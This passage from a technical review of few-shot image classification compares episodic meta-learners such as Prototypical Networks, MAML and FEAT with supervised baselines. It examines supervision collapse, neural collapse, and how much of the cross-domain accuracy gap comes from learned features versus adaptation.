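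The paper's other main piece of evidence is a gap in accuracy on ImageNet classes held out from the Prototypical Network's training. According to the appendix, the network scored 46.4 per cent on these classes (the paper's figure of about 50 is a rounded upper limit), while an equivalent classifier trained on them scored 84.2 per cent. That classifier had trained on all the ImageNet classes, with the full set of training photographs for each, and chose only among the classes present in the episode.

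The 38-point gap therefore has at least two sources. The Prototypical Network's features did not suit the new classes, and it had only a small support set to learn those classes from. Supervision collapse can account for part of the gap, but the comparison does not show how much.

#### An example with two features

Suppose a network describes each image by two numbers, one for colour and one for outline. Its base classes differ in colour, and each contains objects of many outlines. During training, outline only adds noise to the distances, so the network gives outline less weight. This can hurt its accuracy on new classes that differ in outline.

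The model is now given a 2-way 1-shot task. The support image of class A has colour 0.9 and outline 2, and the support image of class B has colour 0.1 and outline −2. A query from class A has colour 0.3 and outline 1.5. A person would easily assign the query to A, because its outline is close to A's and nearly the opposite of B's.

If the network multiplies the outline by a weight $w$, the squared distances from the query to the two support images are

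$$d_A^2=(0.3-0.9)^2+w^2(1.5-2)^2=0.36+0.25\,w^2$$

$$d_B^2=(0.3-0.1)^2+w^2(1.5+2)^2=0.04+12.25\,w^2$$

| Outline weight $w$ | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Assigned class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 12.29 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.53 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.3625 | 0.1625 | B |
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.04 | B |

The two distances are equal when $12w^2=0.32$, or $w \approx 0.163$. The query goes to A at higher weights and to B at lower ones.

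The last two rows give the same wrong answer, but only the error at a weight of 0.1 could be fixed without changing the network that produces the features. At that weight the outline is still faintly present in the features, so a new classifier fitted on the frozen features could get the query right by doubling it. At a weight of 0 the outline is gone, so no classifier built on these features can use it, and in colour alone the query looks more like B.

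The Aircraft dataset may be a real example of this. According to Doersch and colleagues, ImageNet puts all commercial aeroplanes in a single class. A network can therefore give every airliner the same features and still do its training task perfectly, but on Aircraft it has to distinguish one aircraft model from another. This is consistent with the wide gap between Prototypical Networks and Finetune on Aircraft.

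### Neural collapse in ordinary classifiers

A serious objection to supervision collapse as an explanation of why meta-learners do worse than supervised baselines is that ordinary supervised training discards information too. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that appears when an ordinary classifier keeps training after it gets nearly all its training images right. The features of each class gather around their mean. The class means move as far apart as they can, at equal distances and angles (with three classes, at 120 degrees to one another). The weights of the last layer line up with the means, and the network comes to assign each image to the nearest class mean, as a Prototypical Network does by design.

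The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the problem much as Doersch and colleagues do. A classifier's features keep information about the class and suppress the rest, including details that tasks such as outlining objects or completing pictures would need. The supervised baseline's features should therefore collapse too.

#### Evidence that collapse harms transfer

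Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, compared nine ways of training an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet. They tested the networks on eight other datasets, first with frozen features and a new linear classifier, and again after fine-tuning all the weights. The table shows the per cent accuracy of four of these networks on ImageNet and Stanford Cars.

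| Training loss | ImageNet | Cars, frozen features | Cars, all weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the usual choice) | 77.0 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 56.1 | 91.8 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Every alternative to softmax separated the ImageNet classes more sharply. All but squared error were significantly more accurate on ImageNet, but their frozen features were worse for most of the other datasets. The cosine softmax is close to the classifier in Baseline++, so this larger experiment supports Chen and colleagues' suggestion that grouping each class tightly makes features harder to adapt.

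The last column shows where the information is lost. Kornblith and colleagues found that the networks differed only in their last few layers, and that after full fine-tuning the choice of loss function made little difference on average (86.2 per cent for softmax and 85.1 for cosine softmax over the eight datasets). The earlier layers evidently still held information that the last ones had discarded. Few-shot learners may not recover it as easily, because they have only a handful of images for a new task, while these networks had whole training sets.

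Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, also found cases in which more collapse went with worse transfer. In their experiments, the features of training images collapsed, but those of unseen images did not, even for the same classes. According to the review *Neural Collapse* (2022), collapse on the training set does not guarantee good results on new data.

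More recent work supports this, with some qualifications. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested their features on eight other datasets, including birds, aircraft and flowers. Across the layers of a VGG17, stronger collapse went with worse transfer (a correlation of −0.60). They then built two-part networks, preventing collapse in the encoder and forcing it in the final part. With VGG17, a classifier misclassified 41.9 per cent of images from the other datasets when trained on the encoder's features and 66.4 per cent when trained on the collapsed features. The gap was 15 percentage points for a ResNet-18 and 11 for a small vision transformer.

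These gaps exaggerate the benefit of preventing collapse, because the final part was designed to collapse. Compared with ordinary networks, the new encoders cut the error by 7.7 points for VGG17, 1.7 for ResNet-18 and almost nothing for the transformer. The method also replaced batch normalisation with another kind, and for VGG17 that change alone made a difference of ten points. Collapse also decreased with this change, but normalisation may affect transfer in other ways too.

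#### Evidence that collapse helps

Collapse can also be an advantage in few-shot learning. If all images of a new class have nearly the same features, a single example is enough to locate the class. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, used this idea to explain why supervised baselines do so well on few-shot benchmarks. For two classes with feature means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, they measure collapse by

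$$V=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2\,\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}$$

Two classes with variance 1 whose means are 10 apart have $V=0.01$, and a few examples are enough to separate them. Galanti and colleagues show that if $V$ is small on the training classes, it is also small on new classes, provided that the network trains on many classes with many images each and the new classes come from the same distribution as the training classes.

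The random split of miniImageNet roughly meets the theory's condition on the distribution, but a move from miniImageNet to birds or X-rays does not. The theory therefore explains why the supervised baseline is strong within a dataset but gives no guarantee for a held-out domain. *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025) describes how images from a new task can scatter around the tight clusters formed by the pre-training classes. The screws that landed among the buckeyes are an example.

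Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, refine the measure. To tell two classes apart, what matters most is the variance along the line that joins their means, in the direction $u$. With $\Sigma_1$ for the covariance of the first class, the directional version is

$$\tilde V=\frac{u^\top\Sigma_1 u}{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}$$

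If two classes again have means 10 apart, and each has variance 1 along the line between them and 50 in all other directions together, then $V$ is 0.51, which looks bad, but $\tilde V$ is only 0.01. Luthra and colleagues prove that, with plenty of support images and similar variances, the chance of mistaking the first class for the second is at most about $4\tilde V$, or 4 per cent here. With few support images, variance in the other directions matters more because it makes the estimated means less accurate.

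Features can therefore keep much of the information about an image and still work well for few-shot classification. Luthra and colleagues observed this in networks trained on miniImageNet without labels, using four self-supervised methods. Over 1,000 passes through the data, $\tilde V$ fell from between 0.5 and 2 to between about 0.03 and 0.13, while the ordinary measure fell only modestly. However, all their few-shot tests used miniImageNet classes, so they don't show how well such features work on other domains.

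The findings on the two sides are compatible because low variance is useful along the directions that separate the test classes, while losing those directions is harmful. In the colour and outline example, outline was noise for the base classes but became the decisive feature for A and B. The directions that separate the base classes will often also separate novel classes from the same dataset, but there is much less reason to expect this in a distant domain.

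### Do episodes cause more collapse than ordinary training?

Supervision collapse would explain the meta-learners' disadvantage if episodes collapsed features more than ordinary training does. The little direct evidence does not suggest that they do. Medepalli and Doraiswamy (2023), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Meta Learning Models*, measured neural collapse in Prototypical Networks during training on Omniglot, in episodes of 60 classes with five support images each. The ratio of the spread within classes to the distance between them fell during training, and it fell further in a ResNet-18 than in a small four-layer network, but it levelled off well above zero in both. The class means also did not form the regular arrangement that ordinary classifiers approach.

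On this evidence, episodic training pushes features towards collapse but doesn't fully collapse them. However, Medepalli and Doraiswamy did not train an ordinary classifier on the same images, and they measured collapse within single episodes, so their figures can't be compared with those for supervised networks. Results on Omniglot's simple characters may also differ from results on photographs.

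When miniImageNet replaced birds as the training set, Baseline lost 17 points of accuracy on CUB and Prototypical Networks lost 25. Collapse is a plausible reason for much of the shared loss. It explains the extra eight points that Prototypical Networks lost only if episodic training discards more of the information needed to recognize birds than Baseline's training does, or if Prototypical Networks, which fit nothing new at test time, make poorer use of the information that remains.

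## Why might ordinary supervised training give more robust features than episodes?

Episodic and ordinary supervised training can produce different features from the same photographs because their losses depend on different comparisons. A 5-way episode compares each query with five classes, while a supervised network compares each image with all 64 base classes of miniImageNet. An episode also omits many possible comparisons among its own images. Both differences could leave a meta-learner with weaker features. However, researchers have mostly tested them within one dataset, and results for new classes of everyday objects may not hold for X-rays.

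### Five classes or sixty-four

Suppose eight of the 64 base classes are dog breeds, including dalmatians. When a five-way episode contains dalmatians, each other base class has a 4 in 63 chance of appearing in it, or about 6 per cent. About 62 per cent of the episodes with dalmatians therefore contain no other breed, and the network can classify the dalmatians correctly just by recognising a dog. A supervised network always has to tell dalmatians from the other seven breeds.

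The supervised loss also stays high for longer. If the network gives the right class a score of 3 and every other class a score of 0, the softmax loss with $N$ classes is

$$\log\big(1+(N-1)\,e^{-3}\big)$$

When the correct class scores 3 above every other class, the cross-entropy loss is 0.18 for 5 classes and 1.42 for 64, so features that nearly solve an episode still leave a supervised network with a lot to learn. With the scores fixed, extra classes can only raise the loss. *The Role of Global Labels in Few-Shot Classification and How to Infer Them* (2021) similarly shows that the supervised loss is an upper bound on the meta-learning loss, which would explain why supervised pre-training helps meta-learners. This bound concerns the training classes, so it gives no reason to expect better accuracy on a new domain.

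Tian and colleagues tested the effect of merging all the classes into one classification problem. They trained one network with a single output layer for all the base classes of miniImageNet, and another with several output heads that each covered only some of the classes. In 5-way 1-shot tests, the single-layer network reached 62.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.5 per cent for the multi-head network.

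But labelled classes can't be the whole explanation. In the same paper, a ResNet-50 trained on miniImageNet without labels did about as well as a supervised one at 5-shot (73.9 against 73.8 per cent) and slightly worse at 1-shot (56.1 against 57.6). The self-supervised training compared each image with 2,048 others, which fits the idea that the number of simultaneous comparisons matters more than the labels. All these tests used miniImageNet classes.

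### Base accuracy rises while novel accuracy falls

In the Meta-Baseline paper, Chen and colleagues took a trained classifier and continued training it on episodes. They measured base-class accuracy on episodes of new photographs of the training classes, and novel-class accuracy on episodes of unseen classes. During this training, base-class accuracy rose while novel-class accuracy could fall. This happened on miniImageNet, tieredImageNet and a random split of ImageNet into 800 base and 200 novel classes.

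Accuracy on new photographs of the base classes did not suffer, and more data did not help. If the network were simply memorising photographs, the accuracy would have dropped and more data should have helped, so Chen and colleagues call the problem class-level overfitting. The episodes still helped before the decline. Because the team kept the version of the network that did best on the validation classes, the final 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 58.9 to 63.2 per cent.

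The team also trained the same model on episodes alone, without the supervised stage. The table gives its 5-way accuracy on miniImageNet.

| Training | Base classes, 1-shot | Novel classes, 1-shot | Base classes, 5-shot | Novel classes, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, then episodes | 86.42 | 63.33 | 93.54 | 80.02 |
| Episodes only | 86.74 | 58.54 | 94.47 | 74.95 |

Training on episodes alone gave slightly higher accuracy on the base classes but about five points lower accuracy on the novel ones. This is the most direct evidence that supervised training produces features that transfer better to new classes. The drop on novel classes appears even though miniImageNet's novel classes are drawn at random from the same collection as its base classes.

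Chen and colleagues compared the category split of tieredImageNet with a random split of the same classes, which makes the novel classes more like the base classes. With 64 training classes, the episodic stage added 4.2 points at 1-shot on the random split but only 1.5 on the category split. With all 351 training classes, it added 2.8 and 0.8. At 5-shot the gains were smaller, and with 351 classes they vanished on both splits. The experiment changes little besides the split, so it is good evidence that episodes help less as the novel classes become less like the base classes, but it uses only ImageNet photographs.

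The paper's only cross-domain evidence comes from Meta-Dataset. When the model was trained only on ImageNet, the episodic stage made no significant difference. With eight training datasets, it raised accuracy by about 12 points each on Omniglot, Aircraft and Quick Draw and by 5 on Fungi. It lowered accuracy by about 7 points each on ImageNet, Textures and Flowers, and by the most, almost 10 points each, on the two held-out datasets, MSCOCO and Traffic Signs. Average accuracy over the ten datasets was 68.25 per cent both before and after the episodic stage.

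This pattern resembles the divergence between base and novel classes, but accuracy also fell on ImageNet, Textures and Flowers, even though they supplied training classes. Chen and colleagues suggest that the supervised stage, which drew half its batches from ImageNet, had left little room for improvement on similar datasets. Unshuffled video frames may also have lowered the Traffic Signs scores, so the MSCOCO result, a fall from 53.1 to 43.6 per cent, is more reliable evidence that training on episodes can reduce accuracy on a held-out domain.

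### Comparisons that an episode leaves out

A 5-way 5-shot episode with 15 queries per class has 25 support images and 75 query images. A Prototypical Network averages each class's support images into a prototype and compares queries only with these prototypes, so 25 × 75 = 1,875 of the 4,950 possible pairs of images contribute to the loss. The loss leaves out 300 pairs of support images and 2,775 pairs of query images, although their labels are known and could be used to train the network to recognize which images belong together. Only 375 of the 950 same-class pairs contribute.

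Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-shot Learning*, asked how much this waste costs. They replaced the episodic loss with an older one, neighbourhood component analysis (NCA), which has no support or query set. For a batch of $b$ images with features $z_i$ and labels $y_i$,

$$L=-\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\sum_{j\neq i,\;y_j=y_i}\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2)}$$

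Each image in the batch is used as a query and compared with all the others. The loss is low when an image's nearest neighbours belong to its own class.

To find out which difference from a Prototypical Network matters, they changed one thing at a time, with eight images per class in each episodic batch. Dropping the prototypes alone made 5-shot accuracy slightly worse. Keeping the prototypes but no longer separating support images from query images helped a little. Making both changes closed the whole accuracy gap between Prototypical Networks and NCA. It also raised the number of pairs used in a batch of 256 images from 15,360 to 32,640. The classes and the number of images per class stayed the same, so a greater variety of classes cannot explain the gain.

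Another experiment trained NCA on a random fraction of the available pairs. Prototypical and Matching Networks scored about as well as an NCA model that used the same number of pairs, so the episode structure itself brought no benefit. The number of pairs is not the only factor, though. On CIFAR-FS, which splits the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 photographs at random, episodes with 56,320 pairs outperformed episodes with 61,440, probably because they contained nearly twice as many same-class pairs.

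The table gives 5-way test accuracy for ResNet-12 networks, which all assign each query to the class with the nearest mean. The ordinary classifier is SimpleShot, a supervised baseline that Laenen and Bertinetto retrained.

| Training | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | tieredImageNet, 1-shot | tieredImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks, original episodes | 59.78 | 75.42 | 65.80 | 81.26 |
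| Prototypical Networks, best episodes found | 61.32 | 77.77 | 66.89 | 82.20 |
| NCA | 62.55 | 78.27 | 68.35 | 83.20 |
| Ordinary classifier | 62.16 | 78.33 | 66.67 | 81.57 |

Better-chosen episodes closed much of the gap to NCA on miniImageNet, and on tieredImageNet they put Prototypical Networks slightly ahead of the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-FS, 5-shot accuracy ranged from 52.9 to 75.8 per cent depending on how the same batch of 512 images was divided into classes, support and queries.

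Laenen and Bertinetto tested only within single datasets, and extending their explanation to other domains is hard to justify. An episode leaves out the same comparisons whatever the test images are, so the harm should appear within the training dataset too. In the 2019 comparison, however, Prototypical Networks were about level with Baseline on miniImageNet and fell clearly behind only on the birds. The missing comparisons may weaken the features in general, but they don't explain why the gap widened on the birds.

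### A good embedding and a linear classifier

Tian and colleagues compared their baseline, a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on frozen supervised features, with published results on four benchmarks. Two of them, miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, split their classes at random, while tieredImageNet and FC100 split them by category. CIFAR-FS and FC100 both come from CIFAR-100. The table compares the baseline with MetaOptNet, one of the strongest meta-learners of the time, which used the same kind of ResNet-12.

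| Benchmark | Split | Lead over MetaOptNet, 1-shot | Lead over MetaOptNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet | random | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| CIFAR-FS | random | −1.1 | +1.7 |
| tieredImageNet | by category | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| FC100 | by category | +1.5 | +3.6 |

Supervised features have a larger lead when the novel classes come from different categories than the training classes, which agrees with the shuffling experiment of Chen and colleagues. CIFAR-FS and FC100 give a better comparison than miniImageNet and tieredImageNet because they use the same photographs and nearly the same number of training classes (64 and 60), whereas tieredImageNet has far more classes than miniImageNet. The pattern is only suggestive, since the differences are a few points and the MetaOptNet scores come from other papers.

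Some of the baseline's strength comes from its classifier. On miniImageNet at 5-shot, a nearest-neighbour rule got 70.0 per cent and logistic regression on the same features got 78.3. The full version, which also scales the features to unit length and adds altered copies of the support images, got 79.6. The features therefore may not account for the baseline's whole lead over a meta-learner that uses a different classifier.

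Tian and colleagues also tested across domains, with a ResNet-18 trained on the ImageNet part of Meta-Dataset. On each test dataset, they compared their baseline with the best score published in the original benchmark across seven methods and three network designs. Their baseline averaged 68.0 per cent against 60.9 and scored higher on nine of the ten datasets. The exception was Aircraft (63.1 against 68.7), where the better score came from Finetune, another supervised baseline. Their 77.5 per cent on Traffic Signs is somewhat doubtful, given the shuffling problem in other teams' code, but without that dataset the average lead is still 6.7 points.

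This is cross-domain evidence that a plain supervised network can beat the early meta-learners. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the training objective, because the supervised model also had a newer training recipe and a classifier fitted to each support set. An experiment to isolate the objective would train both kinds of network with the same recipe and give them the same classifier at test time.

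### Where meta-learned features do better

Goldblum, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Unraveling Meta-Learning*, came close to that design within single datasets. They trained the networks of two meta-learners, MetaOptNet and R2D2, both episodically and as ordinary classifiers, then tested every network with four ways of adapting to the support set. On miniImageNet at 1-shot, the meta-learned features scored higher in all eight comparisons. With a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates classes by the widest possible gap, MetaOptNet's meta-learned features scored 62.6 per cent and the ordinary ones 56.2.

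At 5-shot, the meta-learned features' lead shrank from 6.5 points to 1.9, and on CIFAR-FS the ordinary features did better (85.7 against 84.2 per cent). The 1-shot lead also depends on a weak baseline. Tian and colleagues reached 62.0 per cent at 1-shot with ordinary training of the same ResNet-12 design, only 0.6 points below the meta-learned features.

Goldblum and colleagues attribute the 1-shot advantage to how tightly each class's features cluster. Like Galanti and colleagues, they measure this by the ratio of variance within classes to separation between them, so a lower ratio means tighter clusters. On miniImageNet the ratio was 1.29 for the meta-learned MetaOptNet features and 3.13 for features from ordinary training. When they added a penalty on this ratio to ordinary training, 1-shot accuracy rose from 56.2 to 59.4 per cent and 5-shot accuracy from 76.7 to 78.2 per cent.

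MAML did not show this effect. Its features clustered slightly worse than those of an ordinary network of the same design (ratios of 3.7 to 3.9, against 3.3). Goldblum and colleagues conclude that only meta-learners that keep their features fixed while adapting to the support set learn tight clusters.

These measurements provide the comparison missing from Medepalli and Doraiswamy's study of Prototypical Networks. For methods with frozen features, episodic training can group each class more tightly than ordinary training does. This could contribute to supervision collapse, although ratios above 1 are far from complete collapse.

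There is little reason to expect the advantage to carry over to other domains. Goldblum and colleagues tested only on miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS. Tighter class clusters were associated with worse transfer both for Baseline++ on birds and for the ImageNet classifiers of Kornblith and colleagues.

#### Noisy labels and missing labels

Supervised training also needs good labels for many classes. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Meta-Learning Out?*, argue that earlier comparisons favoured it, because telling all the base classes apart takes more annotation than telling apart the few classes in each task. They derive upper bounds on the generalisation error of both kinds of training for a fixed amount of annotation. Under certain stability assumptions, the bound for meta-learning is tighter when

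$$N^2k<C$$

where $N$ is the number of classes per task, $k$ the number of images per class in a task, and $C$ the total number of training classes. For 5-way 1-shot tasks with one query per class, $N^2k$ is 50, far below the roughly 1,600 classes of Omniglot and just below miniImageNet's 64. For 5-way 5-shot tasks it is at least 150, so the condition fails on miniImageNet. A tighter bound does not guarantee a smaller error, but the condition agrees with the finding that meta-learners do best at 1-shot.

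Guan and colleagues then gave some training images wrong labels and compared MAML with supervised training, using the same network for both. The table gives 5-way 1-shot accuracy.

| Wrong labels | Omniglot, supervised | Omniglot, MAML | miniImageNet, supervised | miniImageNet, MAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.51 | 94.46 | 47.04 | 46.81 |
| 15 per cent | 82.44 | 91.58 | 38.92 | 41.63 |
| 30 per cent | 64.65 | 80.72 | 29.68 | 37.51 |

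MAML and supervised training perform equally well with clean labels, but MAML is clearly better with noisy ones. The team tracked how much each layer's output changed from one pass through the data to the next. Noise disturbed every layer of the supervised network, but in MAML it mainly affected the last layer, which adapts to each task. However, robustness to wrong labels differs from robustness to new kinds of image, and each comparison stays within one dataset. The miniImageNet scores are also about 15 points below those of the ResNet-12 networks, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

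In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) trained Matching, Prototypical and Relation Networks on episodes from one dataset, with and without class labels, and tested them on others. The eight datasets covered photographs, medical images, handwriting and other symbols. In the unlabelled version, each "class" in a training episode was a single image, and its support examples were altered copies of it. After fine-tuning on the support set, the networks trained without labels were on average 27.7 points more accurate than a network trained on the support set alone. Training with labels gave a gain of 28.0 points, so the labels added almost nothing when the training and test domains differed.

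Of the three methods, Prototypical Networks gained most from training on another domain. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues suggest that averaging the support features transfers better than a learned comparison, which may need more data from the target domain. They did not train an ordinary classifier on the same datasets, so their results can't show whether supervised training would have transferred better than Prototypical Networks.

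## Does the weakness lie in the learned features or in how the model adapts?

A supervised baseline's lead can come from its features or from how it uses the support set. To find out which matters more, an experiment has to combine the features from each training method with each adaptation method. Luo and colleagues did this in 2023 with 25 trained networks and eight adaptation methods.

### Twenty-five networks and eight ways of adapting

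Nearly every combination classified 2,000 5-way 5-shot tasks from each of nine Meta-Dataset sources. The team left out the tenth source, ImageNet, because many of the networks had trained on it. The adaptation methods fall into four groups:

- The rules of Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks (the nearest class mean) compare each query with the support features and fit nothing.
- Logistic regression, a cosine classifier and MetaOpt's linear classifier fit a new last layer to frozen features. URL also freezes the features, but learns a linear transformation of them before it compares queries with the support set.
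- TSA updates only part of the network. For vision transformers, a similar method called eTT takes its place.
- Full fine-tuning updates every weight.

All eight methods need only a network that produces features. Methods with extra trained parts, such as the relation module of Relation Networks, don't fit the grid.

Luo and colleagues conclude that training and adaptation are "uncorrelated", meaning that the ranking of training methods does not depend on the adaptation method, and vice versa. They count two methods as tied if their margins of error overlap. Their grid of results mostly supports this conclusion, with at least one exception. With URL, a Prototypical Network trained on ImageNet scores 69.7 per cent and the meta-learner FEAT, trained on miniImageNet, scores 71.2. After full fine-tuning, the Prototypical Network scores higher, at 78.4 against 76.8 for FEAT. Neither pair of scores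 counts as a tie. Even where the ranking holds, the gaps between methods can change greatly.

### Splitting the gap

The table gives 5-shot accuracy for Prototypical Networks and ordinary supervised networks under the nearest-mean rule and after full fine-tuning. The first column comes from a second grid, run on miniImageNet's own novel classes. The networks trained on miniImageNet are ResNet-12s, and those trained on ImageNet are ResNet-50s.

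| | miniImageNet → its novel classes | miniImageNet → nine datasets | ImageNet → nine datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Network, nearest mean | 74.99 | 63.71 | 68.40 |
| Supervised, nearest mean | 79.97 | 66.96 | 78.96 |
| Prototypical Network, fine-tuned | 79.62 | 74.23 | 78.42 |
| Supervised, fine-tuned | 80.84 | 74.89 | 84.92 |
| Whole gap (last network minus first) | 5.85 | 11.18 | 16.52 |
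| Part due to features | 1.2 to 5.0 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 6.5 to 10.6 |
| Part due to adaptation | 0.9 to 4.6 | 7.9 to 10.5 | 6.0 to 10.0 |

The last two rows show ranges because the split depends on which change comes first. In the middle column, a Prototypical Network used as designed scores 63.71 per cent and a fine-tuned supervised network scores 74.89. Switching to supervised features while keeping the nearest-mean rule adds 3.25 points, and fine-tuning then adds 7.93. In the opposite order, fine-tuning the Prototypical Network adds 10.52 points, and starting from the supervised weights adds another 0.66, which is within the margins of error. In both orders, adaptation accounts for at least 70 per cent of the gap.

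The first two columns show that the difference in features does not grow when networks trained on miniImageNet move to new domains. Under the nearest-mean rule, the supervised network leads the Prototypical Network by 4.98 points on miniImageNet's novel classes and by 3.25 on the nine datasets. But fine-tuning improves the supervised network by less than one point on miniImageNet and by almost eight on the other datasets. In this experiment, the Prototypical Network falls further behind the fine-tuned baseline on new domains because it does not get that gain.

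Training a new classifier on frozen features does not close the gap between the Prototypical Network and the supervised network. On the nine datasets, the Prototypical Network trails by 2.68 points with logistic regression, 3.76 with the cosine classifier, and 3.86 with TSA. Only full fine-tuning brings the two level. The earlier layers of the Prototypical Network probably still hold information that its final features lack. Kornblith and colleagues found something similar in ordinary classifiers, where the training loss mainly affected the last few layers.

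With ImageNet training, much more of the gap between the Prototypical Network and the supervised network remains after fine-tuning. It falls from 10.56 points under the nearest-mean rule to 6.50, but the Prototypical Network still makes 43 per cent more errors than the supervised network, compared with 50 per cent more before fine-tuning. Here the features, or at least the starting weights, are a serious weakness that fine-tuning on 25 labelled images doesn't fix.

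The size of the ImageNet gap is less certain than the size of the miniImageNet gap. Luo and colleagues trained the Prototypical Network themselves but took the supervised ResNet-50 from a software library, so some of the difference may come from how the two networks were trained. However, when they trained supervised and Prototypical Network versions of ResNet-18 on equal numbers of images, the supervised network's lead again widened as the training data grew.

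The share attributed to adaptation may be somewhat too large, because the team chose the fine-tuning settings using validation classes from the test datasets. Traffic Signs has no validation classes, so the team averaged the settings from the other datasets. Someone with only a support set could not tune the settings as well.

### Meta-learners that start from a supervised network

The next table gives the supervised network's lead over each of seven meta-learners in the same test. All are ResNet-12s trained on miniImageNet, and a minus sign means the meta-learner is ahead.

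| Meta-learner | Lead with nearest mean | Lead after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks | 8.05 | 6.96 |
| MAML | 7.31 | 1.76 |
| Prototypical Networks | 3.25 | 0.66 |
| MetaOpt | 1.15 | −0.07 |
| DeepEMD | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| Meta-Baseline | −0.32 | −0.15 |
| FEAT | −2.10 | −1.94 |

Matching Networks stay almost seven points behind even after fine-tuning, so poor adaptation can't be their main problem in this test. However, the team used an already trained copy of that network, and the way it was trained may explain part of the gap. MAML recovers most of its deficit, but its network normalises each image's features using statistics from the whole batch of query images, which Luo and colleagues call an unfair advantage when they fine-tune it.

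FEAT beats the plain supervised network with all eight adaptation methods, but this may not be due to meta-learning alone, because FEAT also uses supervised training. In *Few-Shot Learning via Embedding Adaptation with Set-to-Set Functions*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2018) first train the network as an ordinary classifier on all 64 base classes of miniImageNet. They then take the version that does best on 1-shot tasks from the validation classes and continue training it on episodes. Meta-Baseline and DeepEMD also start from a supervised network.

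FEAT adds a small transformer that adjusts the class prototypes to one another before the comparison. Ye and colleagues reason that the features that separate a cat from a dog may be useless for separating a cat from a tiger, so each task needs its own version of the features. The transformer produces that version in a single pass, without changing any weights. But the grid tests only a network's features, so the FEAT row must describe the features without the transformer. Its two-point lead is therefore evidence that training on episodes can improve supervised features. Better supervised training can help at least as much. IER, which Luo and colleagues class as a supervised method, beats the plain supervised network by 2.3 points with the nearest-mean rule and 2.7 after fine-tuning.

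Ye and colleagues also tested the full model, FEAT, across domains. They trained it on clip art and had it classify photographs from a few clip-art examples of each class. FEAT scored 30.9 per cent, while a Prototypical Network and a supervised network both scored 29.5, so adapting the prototypes helped only a little.

### Does MAML change its features?

MAML does update its weights on the support set, so its poor results on new domains need a separate explanation. The update could change the features to suit the new classes, or leave them nearly unchanged and adjust only the last layer. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), Raghu, Raghu and colleagues call the first possibility rapid learning and the second feature reuse. They trained a four-layer network with MAML on miniImageNet, using five inner steps in training and ten at test time. They then tested it with more and more of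 its layers frozen.

| Layers frozen at test time | 5-way 1-shot | 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| First | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| First two | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| First three | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| All four, leaving only the classifier to adapt | 46.3 | 61.0 |

Freezing every feature layer lowered accuracy by 0.6 points at 1-shot and 2.1 at 5-shot. The feature layers' outputs before and after the inner update had a similarity above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means identical, while the final classifier's similarity was below 0.5.

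These results led to two simpler methods. ANIL ("almost no inner loop") updates only the last layer in the inner loop, both in training and at test time. NIL ("no inner loop") uses a network trained with ANIL but discards the last layer at test time and compares queries with support images by cosine similarity. On 5-shot miniImageNet, ANIL scored 61.5 per cent and NIL scored 62.2 per cent. NIL reached this score without changing any weights on a new task, so MAML's few gradient steps contributed very little beyond what a fixed comparison rule could supply.

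All of these tests used Omniglot and miniImageNet, with training and test classes from the same dataset, so features from training should suit the new tasks well. They show that MAML can do without new features in that setting, but not that it could learn them if needed. To test this, Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021), in *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, built artificial regression tasks. Each task was to imitate a randomly generated network, and these networks differed mainly in their early layers. MAML changed its features far more on these tasks. With an unlimited supply of tasks in a related regression problem, the change measured 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.1 for miniImageNet. Whether MAML reuses features therefore depends on the training tasks, and tasks from a single photograph collection do little to train it to adapt them.

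Oh, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *BOIL*, changed the method instead of the tasks. BOIL reverses ANIL by having the inner update change only the layers below the last one, so the network can fit the support set only by moving the features of each class towards that class's fixed weights. With a four-layer network trained on miniImageNet, 5-shot accuracy on CUB was 53.1 per cent for MAML, 55.8 for ANIL and 60.9 for BOIL. When trained on photographs of cars and tested on miniImageNet, MAML scored 30.6 and BOIL 44.5.

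The BOIL results support the idea that MAML fails on new domains partly because it reuses features that don't fit. But BOIL also beat MAML when tested on the dataset it was trained on, by 4.7 points on miniImageNet and 22 on Cars, so its advantage isn't specific to domain shift. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their training settings suited BOIL better than MAML, although they report that BOIL still does better when each method uses its best settings.

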